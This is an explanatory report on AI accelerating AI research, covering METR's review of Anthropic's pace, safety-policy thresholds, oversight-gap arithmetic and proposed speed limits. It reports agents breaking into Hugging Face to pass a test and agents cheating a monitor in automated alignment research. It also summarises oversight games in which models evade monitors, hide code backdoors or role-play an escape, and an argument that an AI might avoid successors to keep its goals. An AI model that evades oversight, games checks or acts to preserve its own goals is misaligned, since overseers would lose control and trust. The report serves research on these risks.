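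$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is research compute. Allowing for the extra compute, he estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, and he argues that this result doesn't depend on the exact equation.

An example shows why the shares are hard to separate. Suppose labour and research compute both double relative to their earlier trends, and software progress doubles as a result. Doubling labour alone would have raised progress by 46%, and doubling compute alone by 37%. The remaining 17 percentage points appear only when both double. AI's contribution is therefore 63 of the 100 points if we measure what would be lost by removing AI's help and keeping the new chips, but 46 if we measure what AI would have added with the old number of chips. And if the company bought the chips because AI had made its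 researchers more productive, one could trace the whole increase back to AI.

The answer matters more for predictions than for the size of the speed-up so far. If AI labour is the main cause, the acceleration could continue without many more chips, but if research compute contributes equally, it will depend on how fast the company can add chips.

### From twice the pace to superintelligence?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws the most far-reaching conclusion from METR's figures, that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version.

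Cotra first estimates how much faster researchers must be working for the overall pace of progress to double. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software, meaning algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Since growth in training compute hasn't sped up, software has to supply all of the extra progress. If software used to provide half of the total, it must now improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to provide two thirds. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

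Better software requires both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important. On that assumption, if research compute stays on its old trend, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour. AI would then have to multiply labour by 4 to 9 to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic can't speed up hiring to match, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to keep the pace doubled. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, AI is making researchers about ten times as productive. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes in the outside world. That's more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because they would duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

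The guess is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report. But METR considers those reports very weak evidence, and Cotra's chain of assumptions greatly magnifies any error at the start. The following figures leave out the last step and assume that software used to provide half of all progress, that research compute stays on trend and that AI causes all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace compared with before | Software progress | Required gain in labour |
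|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

So METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes roughly 2.6 to 25 for researcher productivity. Extra research compute would lower all these numbers. If Anthropic had twice as much compute as its old trend implied, the ninefold gain in the middle row would fall to 4.5.

Even a tenfold productivity gain today wouldn't show that the loop is self-amplifying. Cotra's last step also gives a reason for doubt, because if AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, it has to grow even faster to increase that pace. An earlier estimate by Cunningham and colleagues put the feedback below the self-sustaining level, though it used a reported gain of only fourfold.

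METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or research compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This is only weak support for Cotra's view, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, METR isn't confident in the result, and Anthropic removed the analysis. METR says only that there is a significant risk of further acceleration.

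Other forecasters have also had trouble predicting the pace. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation instead of its test scores, and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027. He thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolations extend a short recent trend at one company, and it is too early to tell whether that trend will last or is a temporary spurt.

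### What Anthropic's threshold covers

Anthropic had already included a doubling of its pace in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the current wording, which gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated research.

The first test, of *capability and autonomy*, is whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic's November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says the model doesn't seem close to this.

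The second test concerns the rate of the company's overall progress. For it to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline pace. It must also be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so a laboratory that doubled its pace by doubling its staff wouldn't qualify. Finally, continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

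The result can depend on the baseline. The policy compares the current pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. METR's figure of 1.9 uses the pace between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline. If that pace was 10 points a year, for example, but Anthropic had once sustained 13 without AI's help, a current pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the first figure but only about 1.5 times the second.

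This test is also stricter than asking whether researchers are twice as productive, which the policy treats as a separate question. In Greenblatt's model, doubling software progress with the same research compute takes about 3.5 times the labour, so staff could correctly report that AI had tripled their output while the company remained below the threshold.

### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

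In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its best guess there was slightly under two, and it suspected the true figure was lower, but it still thought it plausible that the overall speed-up was already more than twofold.

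METR reviewed both the public and private versions of the report. By METR's calculation, one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The measurements are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the choice of words mattered a good deal. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

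METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low at that date. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so a company can cross it while the risk is still low.

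Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In a filing with the US financial regulator on 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a filing on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses a single model, while the 10 November filing concerns the direction of the whole company.

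On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, and of where it stood against the policy, within weeks. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The company had disclosed only in an amended share prospectus that it had crossed one of its main safety thresholds.

### What happens at the threshold

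Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training models. The policy calls for closer monitoring, and Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests for misalignment, better internal testing of its safeguards, and risk reports that outsiders review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

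Other developers have set different limits. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level, which tests capability, if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Reaching this level called for stronger security. The "Critical" level could be reached in either of two ways. The first was a research agent better than human scientists, which tests capability and autonomy. The second tests speed, and required developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

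In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework distinguished more clearly between accelerating AI progress and automating AI research. The company would reach the acceleration level when the use of a model had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, though the framework set no fixed multiple. It would reach the automation level when a model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. At both levels, the framework called for better protection of the model's weights against theft.

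Doubling the speed of AI development meets Anthropic's test, might meet Google DeepMind's, and falls far short of the fivefold speed-up in the 2025 version of OpenAI's rule. That version was much harder to trigger but required much more once a model triggered it.

### A speedometer that lags

The pace of AI development is harder to measure than a model's capabilities. Testers can assess capabilities by giving a single finished model a set of tasks before its release. To measure a change of pace, they need results from several models over time, and by then the faster research has already happened.

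Suppose an index rises by 1 point a month, individual models normally score up to 3 points above or below the trend, and the pace suddenly doubles. After three months, the extra progress is 3 points, which is still no larger than the ordinary scatter. After six months, it is 6 points and fairly easy to see, but by then the company has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Models also take time to train and test, so the scores reflect research that people and AI systems did earlier.

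Requiring the faster pace to last lengthens the delay. Under OpenAI's 2025 criterion, progress had to be five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to halt. OpenAI labelled this criterion a lagging indicator and the superhuman research agent a leading one.

Anthropic warned in its first share filing, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. It said in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

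Allowing a company to act on what it expects is a sensible way to reduce the delay, and it is how Anthropic came to declare its threshold met. But it replaces a measurement that outsiders could at least partly check with a forecast that they can't. Anthropic didn't let METR publish its forecasts for future models, among other material, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could also forecast less acceleration.

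How much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. A company loses fairly little by adding monitoring and reporting if the forecast turns out to be wrong, so it can reasonably start them on weak evidence. It would lose much more by halting development, so whoever has to order a halt will wait for stronger evidence. A single rate threshold can't serve both purposes well. With a lower threshold for extra monitoring and a higher one for a halt, the company could at least begin to respond before the evidence is complete.

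Capability tests avoid some of the delay but can miss acceleration that comes from people and AI working together, as METR objected in its review of the February report. The tests are also becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research, and reports that these skills are getting harder to measure as they improve.

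In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This approach focuses on how a laboratory has set up the work rather than on how clever a model is or how fast scores are rising.

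For example, two laboratories might use the same model and progress at the same rate. In one, the model suggests changes to the training code and engineers decide which to try. In the other, the model chooses the changes, runs the experiments overnight and adds the successful ones to the code that will train its successor. Neither testing the model nor measuring the rate of progress would distinguish the two laboratories. A rule about configurations could require stronger safeguards in the second laboratory as soon as it adopts this arrangement, before any acceleration appears in the test scores.

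Such a rule would need a clear boundary, which is hard to draw when a laboratory hands over its work to AI one task at a time. If engineers still approve every change but accept 99% of them after a glance, the work is close to automated even though it formally counts as routine development. An inspector would have to check how long engineers spend on each decision and how often they reject the model's proposals, and few people outside the companies can see those records.

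## Why would faster change be more dangerous?

Suppose two laboratories start from the same point and build the same AI system, but one takes five years and the other takes one. The finished system can do the same harm in both cases. If the fast route is more dangerous, it must be because people can do something in five years that they can't do in one.

Ord suggests several such things in the introduction to his paper on the mathematics of growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses many of them in more detail. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote that paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities. It considers an extreme case, in which years of AI progress take months or less, but most of its reasons also apply, less strongly, if the pace only doubles.

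### What people need time for

Testers need time to learn what to test for. In September 2026, after investigating real security incidents its models had caused during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution. Speed didn't cause the failure, since an audit can miss things at any pace. But the next model may fail in a new way, and if models arrive twice as often, testers have half as long to discover the problem and write a test for it.

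People also learn from the harm that weaker systems do. Ord argues that larger jumps between releases would take away the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did little lasting damage, and OpenAI learned a lot about the weaknesses of its training and its test environments. If the first agents to behave like this had been far more capable, they could have done much more harm. This is mainly an argument against large steps, because a laboratory that moves quickly in small steps still produces the intermediate systems, though people have little time to learn from each one.

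Safety measures can fall behind even if AI speeds them up too. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand and respond. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, where both are largely digital, but might not in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

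If a new threat appears once a year and the defence against it takes six months to roll out, society is exposed half of the time. If AI makes new threats appear every month and each defence still takes six months to roll out, society faces about six undefended threats at any moment.

Faster progress can also turn a small lead into a large one. If an index of AI capability rises by 15 points a year, a company four months ahead of its nearest rival leads by 5 points. At 30 points a year, the same four months give it a 10-point lead. Ord thinks this makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who see this coming might attack first. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate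 power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. It expects power to be spread more widely if the explosion also requires new chips and factories.

This last danger doesn't require any misalignment. The AI might do exactly what its owner wants, so better tests of the AI wouldn't help.

Ord adds that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. This danger would exist at any speed, because it comes from letting the AI build the next versions. But people are less likely to notice the corruption if they have only a few days with each version.

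### A simple model of the oversight gap

Simple arithmetic shows how speed and delay combine. It's only an illustration, because nobody has measured how long overseers need. If new versions go into use without waiting for checks, then

$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{rate of change} \times \text{oversight lag}$$

If capability rises by 15 points a year on the Epoch index and overseers' understanding lags by four months, the system in use is 5 points ahead of the last one they understood. At 30 points a year, it is 10 points ahead. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart.

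The gap could become much larger. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of AI research being fully automated. They assume that the feedback stays as strong as recent central estimates suggest and that nothing else slows progress. Both assumptions are very uncertain. If that happened, progress of 15 points a year would become 150, and an unchanged four-month lag would mean a gap of 50 points.

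The formula also assumes that overseers always stay four months behind, which may be optimistic. If they can work through only 15 points of progress a year while the system gains 30, they fall another 15 points behind every year.

Humans would also have more work to review. The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* tries to estimate how much research output they would have to supervise. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. If a company with 2,000 human researchers ran that many, each person would have 10,000 days' worth of research to review every day.

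If each version instead has to pass a check before anyone uses it or builds on it, the gap can never exceed one step, however fast the laboratory could otherwise go. But the checks limit the pace. With steps of 5 points and checks that take four months, the laboratory can make at most three steps a year, or 15 points. To reach 30, it has to take bigger steps, shorten the checks or skip some of them. Faster research therefore makes the checks harder to keep, because the laboratory gives up more progress while it waits.

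### How oversight fails as the gap grows

A 10-point gap is more dangerous than a 5-point gap only if overseers do worse against systems that are further ahead of them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having language models play four games. In each game, one model, called the *Houdini*, tries to evade oversight, and another, called the *Guard*, tries to stop it.

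- In *Mafia*, five villagers discuss and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In *Debate*, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who doesn't know the answer picks one. The judge is the Guard.
- In *Backdoor Code*, one model hides a flaw in a computer program, and another decides whether the program looks suspicious.
- In *Wargames*, one model plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the monitor. A third narrates the events and decides after five simulated months whether the AI got out.

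Every model received two Elo ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

With equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, that falls to about 9%. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In Debate, models with higher general scores were better judges but no more successful at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than reviewers did.

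From the fitted curves, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 general Elo points ahead of its first overseer:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

In all four games, success generally fell as the gap grew. Debate looks much safer than it is, because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time.

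These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so smaller steps don't always help. In an evenly balanced game, oversight succeeds 9% of the time across a single 400-point step. Across two 200-point steps, it succeeds 24% of the time at each step, but only 6% of the time at both. If the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step and 58% with two. A rule that every small step must pass a check is therefore only useful if the check favours the overseers.

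The games are much simpler than real oversight. The models schemed because the researchers told them to, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. Real overseers can also lock a system down or spend months studying it. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because their backdoors worked more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those from weaker models. The study supports the general claim that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, but its percentages are weak evidence about real laboratories. They also can't be converted into the simple model's index points, which are on a different scale.

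Speed could matter even if the gap stayed the same, because small chances of failure add up over many rounds of oversight, just as they do over many self-modifications. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose that each round of oversight fails with probability $p$, that one failure means permanent loss of control, and that rounds come at intervals of $\tau$. The time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is then

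$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}\,\tau$$

If each round of self-modification has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure reaches about 50% after 69 rounds. That takes 69 years with one round a year, but less than six with one a month. More frequent rounds usually involve smaller changes, which might be less likely to go wrong. But for monthly rounds to take 69 years to reach the same risk, the chance of failure per round would have to fall from 1% to about 0.08%.

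### Fast failures without intelligence

In two computer failures, events moved faster than the people responsible could respond, even though neither involved a clever or self-modifying system.

The Slammer worm started spreading across the internet on 25 January 2003. It was 376 bytes long and did little except send copies of itself to random addresses, where it exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, waiting one minute before responding means about 130 times as many infections. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000, and the resulting traffic disrupted flights and cash machines.

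Knight Capital, an American trading firm, released new software on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and the update reactivated an old program there. While handling 212 small customer orders, that program made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails about an error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the trading, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

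These cases show that a simple system can do great damage before anyone understands what is happening, and that people under time pressure can make matters worse. But they are about how fast a system *acts*, while the argument about AI development is about how fast systems *change*. Slammer did not change, and people changed Knight's software only once. Both failures also ended, and neither threatened society as a whole.

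The best chance to prevent either failure came before it began. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months before Slammer, and an automatic limit on trading could have stopped Knight's software within seconds. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal lawmaking, so they similarly conclude that governments would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

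### Is slower always safer?

The unused fix for Slammer also shows that extra time helps only if people use it. A laboratory that takes five years can waste four of them. If its tests can't detect a certain kind of misalignment, the model can pass them every year and still be misaligned at the end. Slow change also makes it easier for people to become dependent on AI without ever deciding to.

Some people who expected slow change have become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano long believed AI would take off relatively gradually and people would make it safe. In September 2026, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One expert's change of mind isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that people who expect gradual progress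 don't necessarily feel safe.

Others doubt that a fast transition is coming. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of the use of AI in AI research, either as the possible start of Good's explosion or as just another tool, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, reports that critics see the milestones mainly as progress in automating coding. Chan and colleagues list reasons why even a real explosion might be easier to handle than it sounds. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, and physical experiments, supply chains and regulators would still slow new technology.

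Slowing down has its own risks. If companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips, they build up computing power that they can later use all at once. Suppose a company's stock of chips doubles every year and it pauses for two years. It could then start a training run four times as large as its last one and produce a much bigger jump in capability than any it would otherwise have made. How serious this is depends on the rules for restarting and on whether investors would keep paying for chips that companies couldn't fully use.

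A pause also gives others time to catch up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. If only the leading companies paused, a year later they might have a dozen rivals at the same level, some of them less careful, and any agreement would need many more signatories. But this would also make it less likely that one company or country dominates the rest, so a pause could reduce one danger of speed while making another worse.

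Delay also postpones the benefits. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, and much of the harm from waiting would fall on people who are ill now.

### Can AI speed up safety research too?

The oversight gap wouldn't grow if overseers sped up as much as the systems they oversee. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether AI could help alignment researchers as much as it helps the people building its successors. A second study in August gives the best evidence so far on this question.

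In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten common faults in small language models. These included deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and *sycophancy*, which here meant giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the model and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the agent's code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on several safety tests and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly got worse.

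For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early trial on a much bigger system, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, that version nearly matched the released model's scores on the same ten faults.

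The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven faults these people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the humans closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the researchers paid people $150.

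Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair contest. The humans submitted an idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The monitors also caught cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), and nobody knows how much they missed. Some agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and others imitated the tests in their training data or hid a step that broke the rules.

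The bigger limitation is the choice of problems. Anthropic's blog titled the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" in the paper's title describes the result better. Each of these faults already had public tests, so a program could measure the agents' progress. The most worrying problems don't have such tests. For example, if a model knows something that its overseers don't, they can't easily check whether a new method makes it reveal this. On such problems, an automated researcher could make a mistake or cheat without anyone noticing. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which matters if teams are to do the safety research.

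So AI will probably speed up some parts of oversight much more than others. In the simple model, suppose AI can shorten half of the four-month lag in proportion to the pace of progress, but the other half stays the same because it is spent waiting for real-world evidence and for people to decide.

| Pace of progress | Gap if none of the lag shrinks | Gap if half of it shrinks | Gap if all of it shrinks |
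|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 points a year | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 150 points a year | 50 | 27.5 | 5 |

At twice the pace, automating half of the work halves the increase in the gap. At ten times the pace, the two months of work that are not automated account for 25 of the gap's 27.5 points.

### Speed limits

Several proposals from 2026 would limit the pace directly. Ord lists possible restrictions, including a monthly cap on capability increases, compulsory pauses at certain capability levels and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on capability increases within a given period, safety conditions for continuing, and ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's policymaker summary of their paper, also recommends agreements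 between countries to pace progress, so that none has to fear falling behind.

A cap of 15 points a year would allow a company to make all 15 in one jump in December, leaving overseers with no intermediate steps to learn from. A cap of 5 points per step, with a check after each, would prevent that. But an average score can also hide a large jump in one dangerous skill, such as hacking, so regulators would need separate limits for the skills that worry them most. They would also need to measure progress before a company built on it, which is difficult, as the lagging indicators at Anthropic have shown.

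Chan and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposals. Governments could abuse the power to slow research, for instance by holding back every company except a favoured one, and slower progress would delay the benefits. If a cap binds only some companies, the others can overtake them, so Chan and colleagues want tools for verifying compliance before anyone signs an agreement.

Some people would rather prepare to slow AI development than slow it now. Clark reports in *Import AI 473* that the American think tank RAND recommends that the United States spend money on keeping its options open, because so much about the next phase is unknown. An earlier paper, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, proposes watching for early signs of an explosion and putting strong safeguards in place before companies automate AI research. If the explosion never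 comes, this approach sacrifices less than an immediate cap would. It works only if the signs appear early enough and people then act on them.

Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found that 25 AI researchers disagreed about whether regulators should set firm limits, or "red lines", although almost all favoured more transparency. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems that are best at coding and research for their own use. A speed limit that counted only public releases would miss those systems, even though they would do most of the work of building their successors.

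## Who or what controls the changes, and what difference does it make?

A speed limit works only if somebody can stop the next version of a system. Suppose a laboratory's training code includes a slow filter that keeps instructions for building weapons out of the data, and someone suggests removing it. Without the filter, training is 5% faster and the model does as well as before on every test of general ability, but it also learns things about weapons that nobody meant to teach it. The change is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI system suggests it. How likely it is to be kept depends on who tests, selects and approves changes, and on who can reverse them.

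### Five ways to run the loop

| Arrangement | Who could stop a bad change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Developers direct every change | Any engineer or manager who notices it | People overlook a fault or give in to a deadline |
| AI proposes and people approve | The reviewers, if they look closely | Approval becomes a formality |
| AI runs the whole loop | Automatic tests, or outside monitors who can shut the loop down | Later versions inherit a fault that the tests miss |
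| A small group commands the loop | Only the group | The AI serves the group against everyone else |
| Competition selects the changes | Each company for its own systems, nobody for the industry | Whatever wins customers spreads, safe or not |

If developers direct every change, the filter can be removed only if an engineer thinks that's a good idea and the colleagues who read the code don't object. This process is slow, and it can fail. OpenAI's staff saw early signs of the trouble that led to the Hugging Face break-in but didn't recognise how serious they were. Still, several people understand each change, and any of them can warn the others about a problem.

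Real organisations mix the arrangements. People may approve every change inside a company while competition determines which company's methods spread. A company can also drift from one arrangement to another without anyone choosing to, for example if its reviewers gradually stop reading what they approve.

### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose four reviewers each check one change every half hour, for a total of 64 changes in an eight-hour day. If one change in 1,000 is harmful and careful review catches 90% of those, a harmful change gets through about once every 156 working days.

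If an AI system starts proposing 640 changes a day, the reviewers have three minutes for each. If a three-minute review catches only 20% of the harmful changes, one now gets through about every two days. A tenfold increase in proposals has led to an eightyfold increase in the harmful changes that people approve.

The laboratory could have another AI system pick out the riskiest tenth of the changes for careful review. If that tenth contained 95% of the harmful changes, one would get through about every 11 days. That's much better than glancing at everything, but nobody would read the other 90% of the changes. Whoever designs the filter would also have more influence over safety than the reviewers.

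Extra time doesn't always help either. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, imagines a judge deciding whether to grant bail to a defendant whom an AI system has labelled high-risk. He doubts the judge would often overrule the label. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in work they know well, reviewers will find it much harder to reject a superhuman system's argument that its successor is safe.

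In the most extreme case Conitzer considers, the AI thinks in concepts that people don't have. He compares asking people for their views to asking a dog whether its owners should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk, but that doesn't help much in choosing a country.

A laboratory can measure how reliably its reviewers catch bad changes by secretly adding harmless imitations and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with images of weapons. The method works only for the kinds of fault that the laboratory already knows about.

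Human involvement in an AI's self-modification loop doesn't necessarily stop the loop from amplifying itself. Better reviewers may catch more bad changes, but in Burtsev's model they can also help make the loop self-amplifying.

### Drexler's development process

People can influence a loop without approving each step. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) distinguishes *participation* (doing some of the work inside the loop) from *guidance* (setting its goals and judging its results) and *monitoring* (watching for danger and intervening if necessary). If a laboratory runs 100 experiments a night, an engineer who has to approve each one will slow the loop down. But a manager can set the goals for the week, and a safety team can watch how the loop uses computing power and test what it produces, without slowing it. Drexler concludes that fast improvement doesn't require people to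 give up control.

Drexler's conclusion rests on a broader argument that AI can improve through many separate tools, rather than through a single agent rewriting itself, as earlier writers often imagined. He points out that AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and that none of them requires a system that can do everything. As AI takes over more of these tasks, the whole process speeds up, possibly without limit. The tools can stay fixed while they help build other fixed tools, and people can test each one before using it.

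Drexler also thinks there's little reason to build an agent that transforms itself. Any technology good enough to create such an agent could first speed up ordinary research, giving developers the same benefits with less risk. They could also have competing systems check each other's work, which is harder if everything happens inside one agent.

Current practice supports much of this. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in September 2026, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. As Drexler expected, the improvement happens in a development process that includes people, and the model doing the work isn't rewriting itself.

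He was less accurate about the tools. He expected a collection of specialised systems, but a single general model now does many of the tasks. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could. It trained a small one from scratch after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several and apparently made some progress. The new model was far weaker than the system that trained it, so the trial shows only that one general agent can carry out all the steps on a small scale.

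The bigger problem is Drexler's assumption that basic AI research can stay separate from the outside world. He thought people could safely let this research run fast because its products would affect the world only once somebody turned them into applications. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in development at OpenAI. Drexler also expected that a system strongly optimised for a task would have no spare effort for anything else, but those agents broke in because they were trying to pass a test.

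Monitoring from outside can still work, but only if the barriers around the loop hold and someone can shut the loop down quickly. Drexler warned that the development services in his model would also make dangerous agents easier to build and could help people who want to do harm.

### Would an AI want a successor?

If AI runs the whole loop, its own goals could affect whether the loop continues. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) argues that a capable AI would often prefer to stop. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a system that plans towards goals would act.

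The usual argument for AI risk is that a system more capable than its creators may have different goals and be better at achieving them. This argument also applies when the creator is an AI. An AI that builds a more capable successor could lose out to it, and so could an AI that retrains itself, since the retrained version might no longer have the original's goals.

Salib thinks copying goals into a successor would be about as hard for an AI as it is for people. In his example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. If it trains its successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The developers would consider this an improvement, but it would be a disaster for the AI that values bending. That AI can't simply copy its values across, because they are spread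 over billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret.

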